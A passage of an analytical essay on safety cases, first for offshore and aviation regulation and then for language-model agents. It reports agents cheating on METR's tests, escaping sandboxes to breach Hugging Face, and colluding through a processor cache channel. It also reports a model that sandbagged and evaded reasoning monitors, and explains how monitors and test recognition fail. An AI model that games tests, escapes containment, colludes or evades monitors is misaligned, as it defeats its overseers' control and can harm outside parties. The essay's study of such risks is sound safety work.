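Leveson also claimed that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson, who helped to develop Britain's offshore regime as a regulator, replies that she gave no source and that North Sea data do not support her claim. But the figures he refers to begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they do not allow a comparison with the years before it. Comparing industries would not help much either, because dangerous industries have more reason to adopt safety cases.

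His reply on prescription is more persuasive. Leveson compares safety cases with the rules for American nuclear submarines, a fairly uniform fleet run by one organisation. Offshore installations differ widely in design and belong to many companies, so detailed rules that suit them all are much harder to write. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the fire that destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, recommended using both prescriptive rules and safety cases, as Britain and Australia do. The same mixture would suit driverless cars. Regulators could require every car to pass a fixed test with a stopped school bus, and let developers argue for the safety of designs that the rules don't anticipate.

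One of defenders' three main answers to confirmation bias is to make authors record defeaters and respond to them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) classifies defeaters from actual cases, and reviewers could use the classification as a checklist. Its value would depend on what it adds to hazard analysis. Graydon and Lehman observe that some published defeaters are simply failures, such as a loss of power, which a competent hazard analysis should already have found. They ask whether the search for defeaters is meant to supplement that analysis or replace it, and at what cost.

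Independent challenge has a longer history. Wilkinson says that British and Australian offshore regulators rely on it to protect against confirmation bias, and he criticises Leveson for paying it too little attention. Greenwell's study gives him some support, since the two reviewers of the aviation cases each found faults that the other had missed. But the Nimrod's independent adviser approved a safety case without reading the reports behind it. Rae and Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that make people feel assured without good reason, and an adviser's signature can have that effect. In the example of the 20 tests, the ten passes would mislead even a careful reviewer who couldn't see the other results.

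The third answer is to monitor indicators that can refute a claim once the system is in service. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) contrasts this with the traditional view, in which engineers establish enough confidence to approve a system and should rarely have to update the argument. On that view, having to change the argument after the system enters service means the argument was invalid from the start, which gives a company an incentive to leave it alone. The European Commission's test of driving indicators did not examine whether a company would withdraw a claim or a vehicle after a poor result.

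Each of the three answers therefore has some relevant evidence, but none has had a controlled test of whether it makes a system safer. Explicit defeaters and independent challenge would be the easiest to test, because researchers could plant flaws in a safety case and compare the results within weeks.

### Who should write the argument?

The same method could test whether an explicit argument is better than a pile of reports. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same evidence, add an argument for only one group, and count the planted flaws each group found. An argument might help reviewers notice missing evidence, but it might also make the developer's reasoning so easy to follow that they don't consider anything outside it. Greenwell's reviewers found many flaws in written arguments, but no second group reviewed the same evidence without the arguments, so the study cannot show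 which effect is larger.

The claim that the developer should write the argument has the least evidence behind it. The developer knows the system best and is responsible for its safety, and an outsider might take months to learn why the engineers chose a particular fallback. Wilkinson says Britain's offshore regime made companies take much more responsibility for managing their risks. But the developer also has the most to gain from approval, and it controls which results go into the document.

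Dividing the work is a possible compromise. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers build the case, a government body or accredited third party check it, and a registry keep the approved versions so that overseers can compare systems and trace changes. The proposal still needs testing. To deal with selective evidence, the outside body would need to see every test the developer ran, including the failures, and be able to order tests of its own.

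## Software agents built on language models

Outside access to test results matters even more for software agents built on language models, because the companies that build them control most of the evidence about them. These agents are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line. A user gives the agent a task in ordinary words. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the model reads the result before writing the next command.

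A software agent built on a language model makes decisions over time, just as a collision avoidance system does. Its policy is the model and its instructions, and the state includes every file, account and web page the agent can affect. Disturbances include misleading error messages and web pages that contain hidden instructions. Early mistakes persist. For example, an agent that deletes the wrong folder has to continue with the files that remain.

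### Why methods from cars and aircraft transfer poorly

An agent has no fixed operational domain, because its users may ask for help with a tax return and then with a server. Engineers also have no agreed model of the disturbances an agent may face. They can estimate the frequency of gusts from weather records, but an attacker who writes a web page to mislead an agent can study the agent first and choose whatever works best.

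Developers retrain their models often. Lee and colleagues point out that many organisations build products on another company's model, which that company may change without notice. An organisation's test results may then describe a model it no longer uses. Developers also discover many of a model's capabilities only after training it, so they can't list all the hazards beforehand.

Finally, an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. The lookup table in ACAS X, by contrast, gives the same advice for the same inputs, whether the encounter is real or simulated. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a harmful action. By the rule of three, its rate of harmful actions should be below 1 in 1,000 tasks. But if it recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only about 300 are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to 1 in 100. If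 it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit on the rate of harmful actions in ordinary use.

### Test scores that depend on how cheating counts

In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). The 50% time horizon is how long a person would need to do tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It does not measure how long the agent can run.

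GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored these attempts.

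| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The upper end of that interval is nearly 900 times the lower end because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Repeating the tasks would not show which figure to use, because the figures differ mainly in what they count as success.

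The lowest figure is METR's standard one, but it is not a cautious basis for claiming that a model is too weak to be dangerous. A model that copied an answer might have been able to work it out itself, and skill at finding exploits is itself a danger. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed none of its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

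Real use can reveal problems that such tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the existing evaluations had not covered, and OpenAI suspended access while it built new evaluations and added monitoring of whole trajectories. OpenAI attributes part of the problem to persistence, since a model that keeps working on a task has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

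### When the test environment leaks

An agent's test environment, or sandbox, is a real computer with restrictions on what the agent can reach. Unlike a simulated car crash, a failure inside a sandbox can therefore have effects outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped from their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The evaluation relied on the assumption that the agents would stay contained, which no result from inside the sandbox could have justified.

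OpenAI concludes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains its most capable models without access to the live internet. The agents use a stored copy of web material instead, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

OpenAI also set its own agents the task of breaking out, and Engadget reports that they escaped from virtual machines, which are programs that imitate separate computers. The agents also found a way to signal each other by manipulating a processor's cache and timing how long data took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws in the virtual machines and added checks for attempts to collaborate.

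Like any attempt at falsification, this exercise cannot prove that no holes remain. The next model may also be better at finding them, so a sandbox that contained last year's agents for thousands of hours may not contain newer ones.

Configuration errors can also defeat a sound design. On 20 September, a model in training used one to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

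### Monitoring actions and reasoning

OpenAI uses several layers of monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a word fragment. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

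To test its monitoring system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, so it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

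The September escape was a fairer test because it was a new incident. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. An agent that issues one command every five seconds would issue 216 commands in those 18 minutes. That delay may be acceptable for an agent exploring a network, but not for one that can delete a database with one command.

In a pilot review earlier in 2026, two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found a more basic flaw, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

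Monitors also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. This can reveal a plan to cheat before the model carries it out, but only if the model writes the plan down. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its documentation reported a "substantial decrease" in monitors' ability to detect misbehaviour from this reasoning, as The Stack noted.

*Astra is hard to monitor* describes two sets of OpenAI tests, one in which the researchers left the model's signals alone and one in which they gave it an incentive to evade the monitors. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When the researchers pushed it to evade detection, it could deliberately do badly in evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI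 found no evidence that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it more reliably does what its developers intend. In a simulation with over 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But the number of flags depends on two things:

flags = misbehaviour × share of misbehaviour detected

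Suppose, using invented percentages, that the monitors caught 90% of GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour and 60% of Astra's. Half as many flags would then mean that Astra misbehaved only 25% less often. If the monitors caught only 45% of Astra's misbehaviour, it would have misbehaved as often as Sol. Detection may have fallen much less for monitors that examine actions as well as reasoning. Still, the number of flags alone does not show whether a model is better behaved or harder to catch.

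METR had raised this possibility in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because the openness suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. METR wrote that it might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, since those models might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks outsiders cannot settle the matter through ordinary testing before release, because they need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

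Other design choices could make reasoning even harder to read. Astra uses a looped Transformer, a neural network that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation without producing text. The experts quoted by Fortune (2026) worried less about its effect on Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitoring.

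### What proof can cover

Formal methods currently offer little assurance about a large language model's overall behaviour. Anthropic's sketches of safety cases (2024) call a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's real-world safety "probably infeasible". Proof is more useful for the simpler software that limits an agent's actions.

For example, developers could require that an agent never send a message outside the company after it reads a private file. A program that checks every command needs to record only whether the agent has read such a file. Model checking can cover both possibilities and every type of command, so it can prove that the program blocks each forbidden message. As with a Simplex fallback, the proof remains valid when developers retrain the model.

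The proof covers only the commands that pass through the checker. An agent could copy private data into a shared document that another program later sends out. A checker that examined only network messages would also have missed the signals through the processor cache. To prove that no information leaves, engineers would have to model every channel it could leave through, and OpenAI's agents discovered a channel that the company's monitoring did not yet cover.

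A simple way to stop the agent is another good candidate for proof. IT之家 reports that OpenAI built a control that halts a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research project to shut itself down. But stopping an agent does not undo what it has done, and an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave the database unusable.

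### From inability to good behaviour

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) argues that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and proposes safety cases as one way to do this. Lee and colleagues credit Buhl and colleagues with introducing the inability argument, which holds that a model lacks the capability to cause a particular harm. If the argument succeeds, reviewers don't need to know how the model would behave if it had that capability.

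A safety case that rests on a model's inability to cause harm can become invalid as models improve. OpenAI classified Astra as its first model with a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A safety case for Astra therefore cannot rest on inability to carry out cyberattacks. The case needs evidence from alignment tests and monitoring that the model will not misuse this ability and that safeguards would work if it tried.

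Lee and colleagues offer developers reusable templates for safety cases. They classify the claims, the arguments and seven families of evidence, including formal methods and data from operation. They provide patterns for four common difficulties: capabilities that developers discover during evaluation, the lack of a known correct answer, frequent updates, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. Building on earlier proposals for dynamic safety cases, they connect claims to live measurements so developers can revise the argument when the model changes.

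When there is no known correct answer, developers can compare the AI system with the people or software it would replace. Lee and colleagues apply their method to a government system for evaluating tenders. Suppose human officials wrongly reject 5% of good bids and the AI system wrongly rejects 4%. The AI system looks better on average, but its errors might all fall on small companies that the officials treated fairly. A claim that the system is "no worse" must therefore specify the group and the harm it covers. The comparison also has a weaker basis if nobody has checked whether the officials' own performance was acceptable, which may be the case.

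In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) draw on the older tradition of safety engineering to call for rethinking the foundations of safety cases for advanced AI. They describe this debate as still at an early stage.

### Safety cases before training continues

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI extended the idea to training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". A safety case written only for release would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, in which the agents did damage before anyone had released them.

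The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the guidelines. Developers should track whether models recognise when they are being tested and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because rewarding innocent-looking reasoning could teach the model to hide its plans. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do and pause a run automatically if nobody responds to an urgent alert. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

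Under OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety, as Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The training team has to respond, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. OpenAI also wants developers to have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem could invalidate the case. These rules address confirmation bias directly, although the dissenter and the reviewers all work for the company that wants to train the model.

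In November, OpenAI brought in four outside organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training.

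Apollo will assess four claims, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' control;
- strong tests do not elicit subversion;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is disposed to subvert safeguards, and that such a model would have tried three times during internal use. If monitors have an independent 90% chance of catching each attempt, finding none lowers the probability that the model is so disposed from 5% to about 0.005%. If the chance of catching each attempt is 40%, that probability falls only to 1.1%. If all three attempts exploit the same blind spot, finding none may hardly lower it.

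The assessors have less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She argued that employees help assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

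Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. This offers better protection than a private report. But Apollo receives "selected" models and "relevant" training data, so OpenAI still influences which evidence Apollo sees.

### Is the evidence strong enough for a case?

The best reason to write safety cases for these systems is that nobody trusts any single test of them. OpenAI now evaluates at each stage whether the combined protections are sufficient. It relies more on sandboxing and monitoring during training, and more on alignment when a model gains broader access. A written case can show reviewers which protection each claim depends on. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts whether OpenAI's plan would be enough but thinks fully implementing it would put developers "miles ahead" of current practice.

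The opposing view is that a safety case cannot make up for evidence this weak. The weaknesses are also related, because the same improvements in a model can help it recognise tests, break out of sandboxes and control what its written reasoning reveals. A faster aircraft may be harder to keep apart from others, but its speed does not help it falsify its altitude readings. Several safeguards for an agent may all depend on the model not being too capable, and this shared assumption is unusually difficult to deal with. OpenAI acknowledges that the complexity added by each new level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

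Both views are compatible with using a safety case to decide against going ahead. In August, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. In September, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded its authority more often. Doubt was enough to justify these decisions, but approving a model requires positive evidence of safety, and current tests of agents cannot support a claim such as "less than one catastrophe in a million tasks". Even 54,000 representative tasks without a catastrophe would only show, by the rule of three, that the rate was below about 1 in 18,000.

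According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed that companies be required to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models cross agreed capability thresholds. The criteria for the first threshold would focus on the ability to monitor models, which is a sensible priority because so many other claims depend on it.

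The thresholds would be harder to define. OpenAI suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.
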